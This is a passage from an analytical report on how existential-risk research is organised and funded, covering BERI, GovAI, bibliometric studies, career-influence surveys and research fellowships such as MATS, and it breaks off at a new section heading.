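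Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, by July 2022 Jaan Tallinn, who also provided CSER's seed funding, had given it more than $7 million, and Open Philanthropy had given more than $3.3 million. BERI offers university groups free services, which BERI (2024) described as a way to "unblock tasks and projects" that are difficult or impossible through university channels. It was then working with 37 university groups, although its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two.

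Groups apply to join the programme, and Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to accept more of them in 2024. Some groups use BERI alongside their university. Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, which works on AI that can cooperate with people, received $59,400 through BERI as well as a gift through the university, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — InterACT Lab*. A professor can therefore hire long-term staff through her department and use BERI for purchases or short contracts that she needs quickly.

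In mid-2023, BERI put the administrative and operational support it had provided since it began working with university groups at just over $6 million. On its homepage, BERI reports more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017 and more than 550 people supported. The $33 million also covers separate projects for which BERI acts as fiscal sponsor, so the $6 million is a better guide to the scale of its help to universities. The smaller figure is not a share of the larger one, because their dates and categories differ.

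BERI has asked its users what would have happened without it, which few organisations in this field do. In January 2022 it sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not otherwise have happened and another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort, leaving 11% for which BERI made little difference. Only one person said BERI had made any projects slower or harder.

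These figures are users' guesses, and people who receive a free service have some reason to praise it. BERI also notes that its averages wrongly treat every user as having the same number of projects. More than half of the users it asked, 30 in all, did not reply. If they had all said that every project would have gone ahead anyway, the average would fall from 35% to 17%. Even that would be a useful result for a very small organisation. However, the survey did not ask about quality, so it does not show whether the projects that would not have happened without BERI were worth doing.

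One commenter doubted that they could have set up an organisation without BERI, and another said it made possible some processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". A third lost BERI's help after leaving the organisation that qualified for it, and had to move their operations elsewhere.

The university may like this arrangement less, because it collects no overhead on money that goes to BERI, even though the people BERI pays may use its rooms and computers. A department that wanted to stop a group from growing could also object to staff it had never approved. BERI works best where the host is slow or inflexible but basically friendly, and it would have done little to protect FHI from a faculty that wanted it to shrink.

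Other academics may have the same difficulties with their universities. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, written by someone who works with BERI's collaborators, considers whether existential-risk researchers meet more obstacles because they attempt strange projects that confuse administrators, but calls this unlikely. If that is right, some of the problems that seem specific to this field come from running a fast-moving group in a university.

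### Gains and losses

The independent organisations are obviously faster, but nobody has measured the difference well. FHI's 308 emails and the BERI users' praise for quick replies are only anecdotes. BERI could measure the difference by recording, for each task, how long the group expected the university to take and how long BERI took. Comparing similar tasks sent through each channel would be better still, since groups are likely to bring BERI tasks that have already gone badly.

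Pay is another possible advantage of leaving a university, because universities usually have fixed salary scales and a non-profit can set its own. GovAI spent $7.1 million on staff costs in 2025, about 60% of its budget. If it had 35 staff on average and its 81 fellows each stayed for three months, that is about $130,000 per person per year. This average includes taxes and visas and mixes senior managers with temporary fellows, so it does not show whether a researcher would earn more at GovAI than at Oxford. Pay at GovAI also has to compensate for the lack of a permanent job.

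A university offers more to people who want an academic career. GPI's staff could list Oxford on their papers, and CHAI's professors can supervise doctoral students for years. GovAI cannot award degrees, so it trains people through three-month fellowships and one-year visiting posts. Even so, it reports 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025 and 81 fellows, although its director gives 74 in the same report. About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. More than 200 people applied for each place, so GovAI could compare its fellows with thousands of rejected applicants.

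GovAI seems to have kept its access to officials after losing the Oxford name. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a British minister spoke at one of its events in November 2025. But it had already built contacts and a reputation at Oxford, and governments were by then looking for people who understood AI. A new non-profit working on volcanoes might find it harder to reach officials without a university's name.

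Leaving a university makes an organisation independent of its host but not of its donors. GovAI's funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which has also paid for much of the work at FHI, GPI, CHAI and CSET. GovAI's board also had close ties to the university centres. Its members included CSET's Toner, the former FHI researcher Toby Ord, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director. Their knowledge of the subject is useful on a board, but they are less likely than outsiders to question the assumptions they share with the staff.

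Outsiders also find it harder to check who funds an intermediary. BERI's *Transparency* page links to tax filings, annual reports and audited accounts, but the charity names donors only with their permission. A professor who uses BERI may know who paid for her engineer even if her university and readers do not.

### Comparing so few cases

The closures of FHI and GPI are weak evidence that centres should avoid philosophy faculties, since both institutes dealt with the same faculty and GPI's reason for closing is unknown. CHAI and CSET differ from the Oxford institutes in country and subject as well as host, and CSET started with more money than FHI raised in its whole history. An equally well-funded centre in an Oxford department of politics might have done just as well.

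The best available comparison is between GovAI and GPI. Both took their names at Oxford in 2018, received money from Open Philanthropy, and shared a building for a time. GovAI left the university and had 40 staff by the end of 2025, while GPI stayed and had closed by then. But they worked on very different subjects. Public interest in AI grew enormously over those years, and GovAI's research was directly useful to officials and companies with decisions to make. GPI worked on questions such as how to act when the probability of success is tiny, and leaving Oxford would not have created the same demand for its research.

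GovAI's parent institute could not hire, but GovAI could once it had left, so independence was better than staying for that team at that time. This is the strongest conclusion the comparison supports, and it applies only to GovAI. CSET grew inside Georgetown, which is a good reason not to recommend independence to centres whose hosts are willing to appoint people. Other spin-outs may have run out of money and closed without publishing a history. Estimating the odds for a group that is thinking of leaving would therefore require a list of all the groups that tried, compiled from records of their initial grants.

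## What counts of publications show

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, covers thousands of documents at once, so it can show roughly how large existential-risk research has become and who writes it, which histories of single centres cannot. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) attempted a bibliometric study of the whole field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*.

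### From 3,437 records to 1,105

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where available, full text. It returned 3,437 documents. Some had nothing to do with human extinction, since people also write about existential risks to a patient or an industry.

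They sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. Suppose two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which 200 documents in the set cite, and a report on grain stores, which only four cite. The article adds 1/200 to the strength of the link and the report adds 1/4, for a total of 0.255. The report counts fifty times as much because a rarely cited source is better evidence of what the two papers have in common.

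A standard program then grouped the documents into clusters with many strong links. The team dropped clusters of five or fewer documents, along with documents that shared only one reference with the rest. About half of the original documents had no connection to the main group, in some cases because OpenAlex had a wrong or missing reference list. The team reviewed these by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately.

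Next, the team members read the titles and abstracts in each cluster and removed eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant. They then divided the rest among themselves, read the main documents in each, and removed three more. This left ten clusters with 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had found.

In a report that accompanies the preprint *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), an anonymous referee approved of the methods but noted that much of the sorting was subjective, so a repeat would probably not give exactly the same results. The code and data are public, so a sceptic can redo the clustering and make different judgements.

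### Growth and topics

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Growth averaged about 23% a year, so the yearly total doubled about every three years and four months.

*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on research standards in AI, gives yearly publication totals for two established fields, both of which grew more slowly than existential-risk research. Between 2019 and 2024, output rose by 26% in biomedical and clinical research and by 72% in information and computer science, or about 4.8% and 11.5% a year. Neither figure describes science as a whole, and the years only partly overlap with those of Jehn and colleagues. Existential-risk research grew by 23% a year, about twice the faster of these rates, but that is much easier to do from a base of 10 documents. It took 13 years to add about 140 documents to its yearly total, while biomedical research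 added more than 300,000 in five.

A bigger problem is that the search counts only publications that use one of two phrases. Both were still new in 2010, and "global catastrophic risk" had become known only through Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book, so few authors used either. Someone who studied nuclear winter throughout this period would be counted only after starting to use one of the phrases. Some of the growth may therefore come from existing research under a new label. FHI could fairly claim some credit for spreading the label, but that is a smaller achievement than getting people to do new research.

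The number of documents fell in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers turned to COVID-19, since the pandemics cluster grew that year while the others shrank or stayed level. FHI's own project to forecast the spread of the virus fits this explanation. However, many papers dated 2020 would have been written before the pandemic, and chance affects yearly totals in a field this small. For example, the special issue that followed CSER's first conference had 14 papers, enough to raise a year's total noticeably.

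The ten clusters cover the field's foundations, artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to change human nature), food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's documents, and climate change comes second. The food-security cluster began only in 2015. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scientists have studied it for as long as they have studied climate change.

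Jehn and colleagues relate the emphasis on AI to the field's history. A second referee objected to an early version of this claim because Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 book only one chapter. The referee thought the emphasis came later, as researchers studied the subject more. FHI's history supports this, since AI became the main subject of Bostrom's book project only after 2009. But AI was advancing quickly in those years, so researchers might have turned to it without FHI's example.

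### Who writes the papers

The two most prolific authors are Seth Baum, who leads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Both organisations are non-profits outside any university, though Denkenberger has also held ordinary academic posts. A researcher can evidently publish a great deal on these risks without belonging to a university centre, but many of the other prolific authors worked at CSER or FHI.

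Measuring influence changes the order. By citations and OpenAlex's relevance score, the most prominent works are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book and *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's survey of existential risks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Bostrom and Ord both worked at FHI, so counting documents understates the institute's place in the field, even if the 2002 paper is excluded because it predates FHI.

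Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific authors are women. The share of men reaches about 85% in the food-security cluster, where a small group writes most of the papers. The pandemics and biotechnology clusters are the closest to an even balance.

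The method probably exaggerates how concentrated the field is. Colleagues at one institute tend to cite the same works, so their papers are strongly linked. A paper on existential risk by an engineer in Brazil who cites only engineering papers is more likely to fall in the unconnected half, which the figures for country and gender leave out.

The field has no common journal. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most papers overall, but *Futures* serves only the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* serves only two clusters concerned with AI and reasoning. Jehn and colleagues would like a new open-access journal, though they concede that the field may be too small for one, or that researchers may do better to publish in other fields' journals.

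### Why the centres are hard to see

OpenAlex mostly records universities and does not divide them into smaller units. It lists a CSER paper under Cambridge and cannot separate FHI's papers from those of the Global Priorities Institute. Counting a centre's output means matching authors to staff lists by hand.

Even a careful match would miss much of the work. Modellers who study the climate after a nuclear war rarely use either search phrase. Jehn led a 2024 study on seaweed as food after a nuclear war that mentions neither phrase, so his own review does not cover it. Many researchers on advanced AI post their work on internet forums, which OpenAlex does not index. Ranking centres by these documents would favour those that write about catastrophic risk in general over those that work on a particular technical problem.

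Five of the review's nine authors worked at organisations it covers, two at ALLFED and three at CSER, so they formed a majority in the votes on which clusters were relevant. Baum and Denkenberger commented on drafts. Open Philanthropy, which funded several of the centres, also funded the review. These ties cast little doubt on the raw count, which anyone can repeat, but they are a reason for more caution about the conclusion that the field is now "firmly established", which the authors' employers and funder would welcome.

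The growth in publications came in the years after FHI and CSER opened, but this is weak evidence that the centres caused it. Concern about climate change, progress in AI and a pandemic also gave people reasons to write about global catastrophe in those years.

### Readers who could not agree

An earlier bibliography relied on people, rather than shared references, to identify relevant publications. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024; first published in *Futures* in 2020) describes a database that CSER built by searching Scopus, a commercial catalogue. The search terms were much wider and included "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". Anyone could volunteer to read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant.

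By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 had at least one vote for relevance. Of the 5,961 publications that two or more people had read, 1,722 had at least one such vote but only 628 had two. The field is therefore nearly three times as large when one vote is enough as when two are required. Readers agreed more often about biotechnology and AI than about war or failing ecosystems, which suggests that they had a clearer idea of the field's newer subjects than of its borders with older disciplines.

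The team also used the readers' decisions to train a neural network to pick out relevant papers from new search results. In a test, its most inclusive setting found about 96% of the relevant papers, but only about a quarter of the papers it picked were relevant. A stricter setting raised that share to half but missed half of the relevant papers. This is good enough for a monthly reading list, which is how CSER used the network, but a count based on its picks would need human checking.

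Shackelford and colleagues report that publications appear to have risen rapidly after 2000 and then fallen rapidly after 2010. Jehn and colleagues nevertheless write that the database matches the upward trend they found. CSER updates the database every month, so Jehn and colleagues may have used later entries, but neither paper explains the difference. This discrepancy makes the 23% growth rate less certain.

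Many of the volunteers on CSER's bibliography project were previously unknown to the centre, and the team says the work was helping it recruit people to its research network. This is modest evidence, based on CSER's own account, that the centre can bring people together.

### Counts of AI safety papers

Two recent counts cover AI safety, the part of the field that has grown fastest. Both used a large language model to identify safety papers from their titles and abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of those accepted) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that the share of safety papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in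 2025.

The two counts agree closely for 2025, when the forum post's figure is 6.1%. They cover some of the same conferences and use models from the same company, so they could share errors. But their authors had different aims. A training organisation for AI safety supported the forum post's count, while Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro checked their results against a second model, which agreed on 98% of the first screening decisions but less reliably on whether safety or ethics was a paper's main concern. The forum post gives no error rate.

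Only some of these papers concern existential risk. Of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, 72% are about how models work internally, how to provoke them into bad behaviour, or how to train them to follow human intentions. Four topics more closely related to catastrophe account for 1.3%: controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The same four topics make up about 4% in the forum post's count.

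A broader definition gives a far larger number. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's CSET, estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The subject has no widely accepted boundaries, as ETO acknowledges in *How we define AI safety*.

| Count | What it covers | Who or what judged relevance | Relevant items |
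|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex, to July 2024 | Shared references, then the authors | 1,105 |
| Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus, to August 2018 | 51 readers | 2,313 with at least one vote |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | A language model | 2,328 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Language models, with human checks | 2,182 |
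| ETO | Articles in English, 2018–2023 | A trained classifier | About 45,000 |

The forum post gives the closest estimate of how much of the growth came from the field's own institutions. Its authors searched the full texts of papers for a list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a connection in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. The field's institutions were backing far more papers, but most of the increase came from people with no recorded tie to them. The authors estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this result.

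Most of those researchers probably had other reasons to take up the subject. Safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%, soon after chatbots came into wide use. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had existed for seven years by then. The center could still have had an indirect effect, by training people who later taught others or by making the subject respectable, but that effect would not appear in acknowledgements.

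A university does not need a centre to publish heavily on AI safety in the broad sense. ETO's *AI safety* page puts Carnegie Mellon first for 2019 to 2024, with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua in Beijing with 588. Berkeley has 412, and neither Oxford nor Cambridge is in the top ten. These totals partly reflect the size of each university's computer science department, so they are a poor guide to what a centre adds.

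### Following authors instead of papers

A better test would track individual researchers before and after they joined a centre. Investigators could start with everyone who took a research post at FHI, CSER or the Global Priorities Institute, and match each one with an author who never joined a centre but had the same discipline, a similar publication record and some earlier interest in catastrophic risk. They would then compare how many papers on existential risk each person wrote in the three years before the joining date and the five years after it.

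Suppose the people who joined went from 0.4 such papers a year to 1.6, while the matched authors went from 0.4 to 1.0. The estimated effect of joining is the difference between their gains, 1.2 minus 0.6, or 0.6 papers a year. Looking only at the centres' staff would double the estimate, because it would include growth that was happening anyway.

The centres have employed few people, which limits how precise the estimate could be. If each group had 60 people, and the change in each person's yearly output had a standard deviation of 1.5 papers, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.5 papers a year. The study could probably detect an effect of 0.6 papers a year but could easily miss one of 0.2.

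Matching would not remove every difference between the groups, since people who apply to a centre already plan to work on existential risk. Runners-up for the centres' posts would make a better comparison, if the universities still had their names and agreed to share them. At least two readers who did not know where the authors worked should judge which papers were relevant, because a search for "existential risk" would favour the centres, whose staff are likely to pick up the phrase from colleagues.

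Such a study would miss people whom a centre influenced without hiring. If some of the matched authors had attended its workshops, the estimate would be too low. Comparing whole universities would capture some of this influence, and OpenAlex's records are detailed enough to compare Cambridge's output before and after 2012 with that of similar universities. But if Cambridge's total rose because CSER had hired people who would have written the same papers elsewhere, the increase would add nothing to the field's output. The investigators would therefore need to trace where the new authors came from and what they had been working on.

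## What surveys and career records show

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had brought them into existential-risk research, to help it decide which efforts to recruit and support such people were worth funding. *Introduction & Takeaways*, by Eli Rose, summarises the results. Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, and both worked at Open Philanthropy, so the funder was partly studying the effects of its own grants.

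### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

People could take the survey only by invitation. Rose and Zabel asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people who did, or wanted to do, longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future. They wanted people whose careers seemed unusually valuable and who had mostly come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017. To help the advisers judge value, Rose asked whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being permanently kept out of the field.

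Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. About 90% (217) replied, even though Rose guesses that the questions took around three hours. With so few refusals, the main source of bias is the choice of whom to invite. A chemist who attended a workshop at CSER, lost interest and went back to chemistry would not have received an invitation. Rose therefore warns that the data mostly describe success stories. Some of the advisers also worked at organisations the questionnaire covered, and leaders of several of these organisations, including FHI, commented on its design.

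Many respondents were not academics. According to Rose, 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one. Others worked on AI policy or on expanding the effective altruism movement. A centre that mainly influenced professors could therefore have done badly in this survey even if it did a great deal for its academic field.

### How respondents divided the credit

Respondents first wrote about their lives since their teenage years and chose the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups connected with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures:

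| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | The four factors each person chose, of any kind | Few people name any one organisation |
| Mentions | Everything people brought up in their own words | A passing remark counts as much as a turning point |
| Impact points | Ratings of the 34 listed influences | The list prompts people, and the scale is arbitrary |
| Top influences | The three most helpful items on the list | The list prompts people, and moderate effects disappear |

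An answer of "slightly helped" counted as 1 impact point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, with matching negative scores for hindrances. A centre that helped one person a lot therefore scored the same as one that slightly helped ten.

Across the listed items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writings 20–30%, and discussion groups 10–20%. When conversations with particular people are also counted, organisations receive roughly 40%, individuals 30%, writings 15% and groups 10%, though only the top-factors measure allows this comparison. The line between an individual and an organisation is also rather arbitrary, since a student whose career changed after talking to an FHI researcher could name either the researcher or FHI.

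FHI was the only university centre in Rose's top tier. The others were 80,000 Hours (a careers-advice charity), the Centre for Effective Altruism, student and local groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. This is a good result for an institute with about 40 staff at its largest, especially as the survey counted Bostrom's writings separately. But fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put FHI among their top four factors. It still came fifth on the unweighted version of the measure because the answers were so varied. About 62% of the factors people chose were things like a supportive family or the effective altruism community in general.

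The form of the question also affected the answers. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote freely. Local and student groups did better without the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by omitting one of their own top four factors from their top influences while including something they had ranked lower. Rose suspects that people sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like an organisation instead of whether it helped them. Rose sensibly advises giving the four measures about equal weight, but averaging them won't remove an error they share, and all four rely on people's judgement of how their own lives would otherwise have gone.

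### Weighting people by their expected value

Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had helped the people likely to do the most good, so it weighted each respondent by the estimated value of their career. Two people with a weight of 50 together counted as much as one with a weight of 100. One adviser proposed weights for all 217 respondents, other advisers changed those they disagreed with, and Rose averaged the results.

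A few large weights can change a ranking. Suppose nine respondents each have a weight of 20 and a tenth has a weight of 180. If only the tenth names a certain centre, that centre gets 10% of the unweighted credit and 50% of the weighted credit. Similarly, OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

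The weights make sense for a grant-maker that cares more about some careers than others. They are also guesses by a small group of advisers, who tended to give higher weights to people who had worked in the field for longer. Rose found that the main results barely changed without the lowest-weighted 30% of respondents. This is reassuring about people the advisers hardly knew, but it doesn't test the largest weights, which matter most.

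### Student groups near the centres and far from them

University groups received 64% of the unweighted credit that respondents gave to effective altruism groups, and 76% of the weighted credit. Rose attributes 44% and 53% respectively to the groups at four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. FHI, GPI and CSER were in Oxford and Cambridge, where students could easily meet their researchers, so the centres may deserve some of the credit that went to the student groups there. This is less likely to apply to Stanford and Harvard, which are thousands of miles from all three institutes.

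Many respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Someone who starts a student group on existential risk is already interested in the subject, though running the group may well deepen that interest.

Rose names MIT as a university where student groups might have had much more effect than they did, yet 7% of the respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and the two English universities about 12,000 each, so an MIT undergraduate was more than twice as likely as one at Oxford or Cambridge to end up in the survey. This may be partly because MIT teaches mostly science and engineering, which suits AI research. Even so, many able students evidently reached the field without a strong local group, and some Oxford students who credited their group might have reached it without one too.

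### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Its post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives some of the results, and uses "capacity-building" to mean getting more people to work on catastrophic risks and helping them do it. The figures below are for the top four influences that people named without being shown a list.

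| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| SERI MATS, a research fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| GPI | 5 | 2% |

Even if one credits FHI with everything Bostrom and Ord wrote, the total is at most 33 people, or 10%. CSER is not among the common answers. Based on the published table, the university centres therefore played a small direct role in people's careers, far smaller than student groups did.

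The survey's timing was unfavourable to FHI, however. Coefficient Giving says the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and FHI could not take on new staff or research scholars from late 2020. The funder also found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. The two samples differ too much for anyone to conclude that FHI's influence fell between 2020 and 2023.

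Coefficient Giving also emphasises that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. The post uses this to encourage readers to take jobs in capacity-building, which its writer considers massively underrated. But the respondents knew who was asking, and some of them worked for capacity-building organisations. And when a programme selects people who are already keen, they will often name it whether or not it changed what they did.

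### Research fellowships

Fellowships are better documented than conversations or books because they have application forms and dates. However, a list of good placements does not show what a fellowship added, as is also the case with FHI's Research Scholars Programme and GPI's predoctoral programme.

When someone goes through several programmes, it can be hard to tell how much each one contributed. One woman in Coefficient Giving's post joined Oxford's effective altruism group, where someone told her to apply for the Cambridge fellowship now called ERA. She spent a summer there thinking about AI safety with other fellows, then took a fellowship at GovAI, which she found even more helpful, and later applied to Open Philanthropy. The student group, ERA and GovAI could each count her as a success, so adding up their claims would count one career three times.

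MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, is the largest programme in this comparison with published follow-up data. Full-time students at Stanford started it, and its early name, SERI MATS, included the initials of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It now operates outside the university, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort.

In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the former fellows who answered were doing alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Only 72 people answered, 46% of those asked. The true share would be 36% if everyone who did not reply had left alignment research, and 90% if they were all still doing it. It is probably between 36% and 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

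MATS paid fellows $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of its alumni told MATS they would have taken part without pay. These people were evidently already keen on the work. The stipend is only part of the cost of a place, which also includes mentors' time, offices and staff.

MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, reports about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, or 18 per place. It also covers a survey of alumni from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 replies, but its career figures are not reliable. Combining the cohorts in its table puts about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 81% at the companies that build the most advanced AI, which is possible only if most respondents were counted in both groups. The text below the table gives 50–80% or more for safety organisations. It also ranks professional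 connections above gains in skill, although 32 people in the table named skill and 24 named connections.

### How many of the fellows would have entered anyway?

Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people and 60 of them enter the field. Its organisers also follow up 100 similar applicants whom they rejected and find that 45 of them entered too. About 45 of the fellows would probably have entered without the fellowship, so it added about 15 people. If each place cost $20,000, the cost per additional researcher would be about $133,000. Dividing the total cost by all 60 would give about $33,000 and make the programme look four times as cost-effective as it is.

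Even the 15-percentage-point effect is uncertain, because with 100 people in each group the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with an effect anywhere from about 1 to 29 points.

A larger sample would reduce that margin but would not remove bias. The organisers presumably picked the people they thought most promising, using interviews or references that a later comparison cannot fully account for. If 55 of the fellows would have entered without the programme, because they were keener or more able than the rejected group, the true effect is only five. Rejection may also lead some applicants to give up, so that fewer of them enter than if they had never applied, which would further exaggerate the programme's effect.

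Rejected applicants may also find help elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's post describes a physicist who applied unsuccessfully to FHI and then joined the pilot of SERI MATS. He has co-led MATS since late 2022. A study of FHI's applicants would correctly count him as entering the field without FHI, but he had another programme's support. Suppose 10 of the 45 rejected applicants in the example entered only because a different fellowship accepted them. Without any fellowships, 35 would have entered, and the gain for the 100 fellows would be 25. A donor deciding whether to fund this one programme needs the original gain of 15, while a donor deciding whether fellowships are worth having at all needs the 25.

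The answer also depends on when the organisers check. One of the funder's staff said in the same post that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made them useful much sooner, but that they would probably have reached AI governance anyway. Organisers could correctly credit the programmes with an additional worker after one year, but not after ten. Getting someone into the field a few years early may still be worth a lot if AI is advancing quickly. A former MATS fellow reported reaching their position more than six months sooner.

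### A lottery for the last places

A lottery among near-equal applicants would directly address selection by the organisers. Suppose a programme has 120 places and 90 obvious choices. Its reviewers cannot confidently rank the next 60 applicants, so they admit 30 at random and reject the rest. Ability and enthusiasm will then differ between these two groups only by chance. The programme loses very little quality, since its reviewers had no good reason to prefer either group.

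Thirty people in each group is too few to distinguish a difference like 60% against 45% from zero. Four such rounds would give 120 winners and 120 losers, which would be just enough, since the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Several fellowships could get an answer sooner by using the same procedure and combining their results.

MATS already collects some of the data it would need for a lottery among applicants. For its main research track in 2026, it combined scores for research skill, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 applicants advanced to be ranked by mentors. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* examines whether there is a score above which extra points don't improve an applicant's chances. Applicants above such a score would be good candidates for a lottery if mentors also had no strong preference among them.

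The organisers would still have to find out what happened to the unsuccessful applicants, who would have no obligation to reply. Checking public career profiles and paying people to reply would help. The result would apply only to borderline applicants. The 90 obvious choices might gain less from the programme, because they would have succeeded anyway, or more, because they make better use of a good mentor.

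### Applicants, mentors and money

Training more people increases research output only if someone can employ them. If employers have a fixed number of posts, the 15 extra entrants in the example will mostly take jobs that other people would have filled, and the field gains only if the entrants do those jobs better than those people would have.

Staff capacity seems to limit the largest funder more than money does. Coefficient Giving expected to allocate around $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained" in an advertisement for more than ten staff. Such a claim is to be expected in a job advertisement, but the amounts support it. Its capacity-building team has 11 people and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per person. A small centre can still be short of money if nobody at the funder has time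 to consider its application.

There is no shortage of applicants either, judging by the numbers at MATS and GovAI. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that extremely selective hiring kept promising people out, and that AI was making this worse by raising the standard for new employees. MATS recommends, among other things, that mentors evaluate fellows in a standard way and that fellows work on code that organisations use. Employers would then know more about candidates, who would also have more relevant experience. MATS trains such candidates itself, and the people it interviewed already had jobs in the field, so interviews with rejected applicants would be a useful check.

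People who can lead others seem harder to find. According to Coefficient Giving's post, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses many AI safety organisations, was looking for a chief executive. Another member of the funder's staff describes many projects that need a founder or a couple of very good hires. Supervision also takes many people, since at MATS's current ratio another 120 fellows would require about 100 more mentors. Most of this evidence comes from organisations that were recruiting at the time, but it is consistent with the experience of CSER, which had distinguished founders but could not find money for a project manager.

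Worries about job security may keep some capable people away from these roles. One reader of the post thought many people feared that capacity-building was not a real career, and suggested that the funder promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone who tried it, failed and could not find another decent job. FHI's short contracts may also have put off experienced researchers.

The number of AI safety jobs is growing, but probably not as fast as AI itself. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which argues for more people to enter the field, reports that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff. Adding up the staff of AI safety organisations would include GovAI's lawyer and office manager but miss a professor who spends a third of her time on safety. Such a count could suggest that the growth is happening outside universities simply because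 independent organisations publish staff lists. It could miss many people, since most AI safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 had no recorded connection to the field's own organisations. A fair comparison would separate researchers from support staff and count part-time work by the share of time spent on it, both in universities and elsewhere.

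## Interview and document studies of funding and independence

Many of the private donors who built existential-risk research already believed that it was urgent. Critics say their money affected the field's views as well as its size. A donor can have this effect without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Suppose ten applicants think advanced AI is the greatest danger and ten think a chain of smaller failures is. If a donor who agrees with the first group funds eight of them and two of the others, four-fifths of the funded researchers will share the donor's view.

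This kind of influence is hard to detect. All ten funded researchers could truthfully tell an interviewer that nobody had pressured them, and a reader of their publications could see that they agreed but not why. The donor's file of rejected applications would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see such files. Critics of the field have mostly had to rely on published texts and interviews with people inside it.

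### The techno-utopian approach

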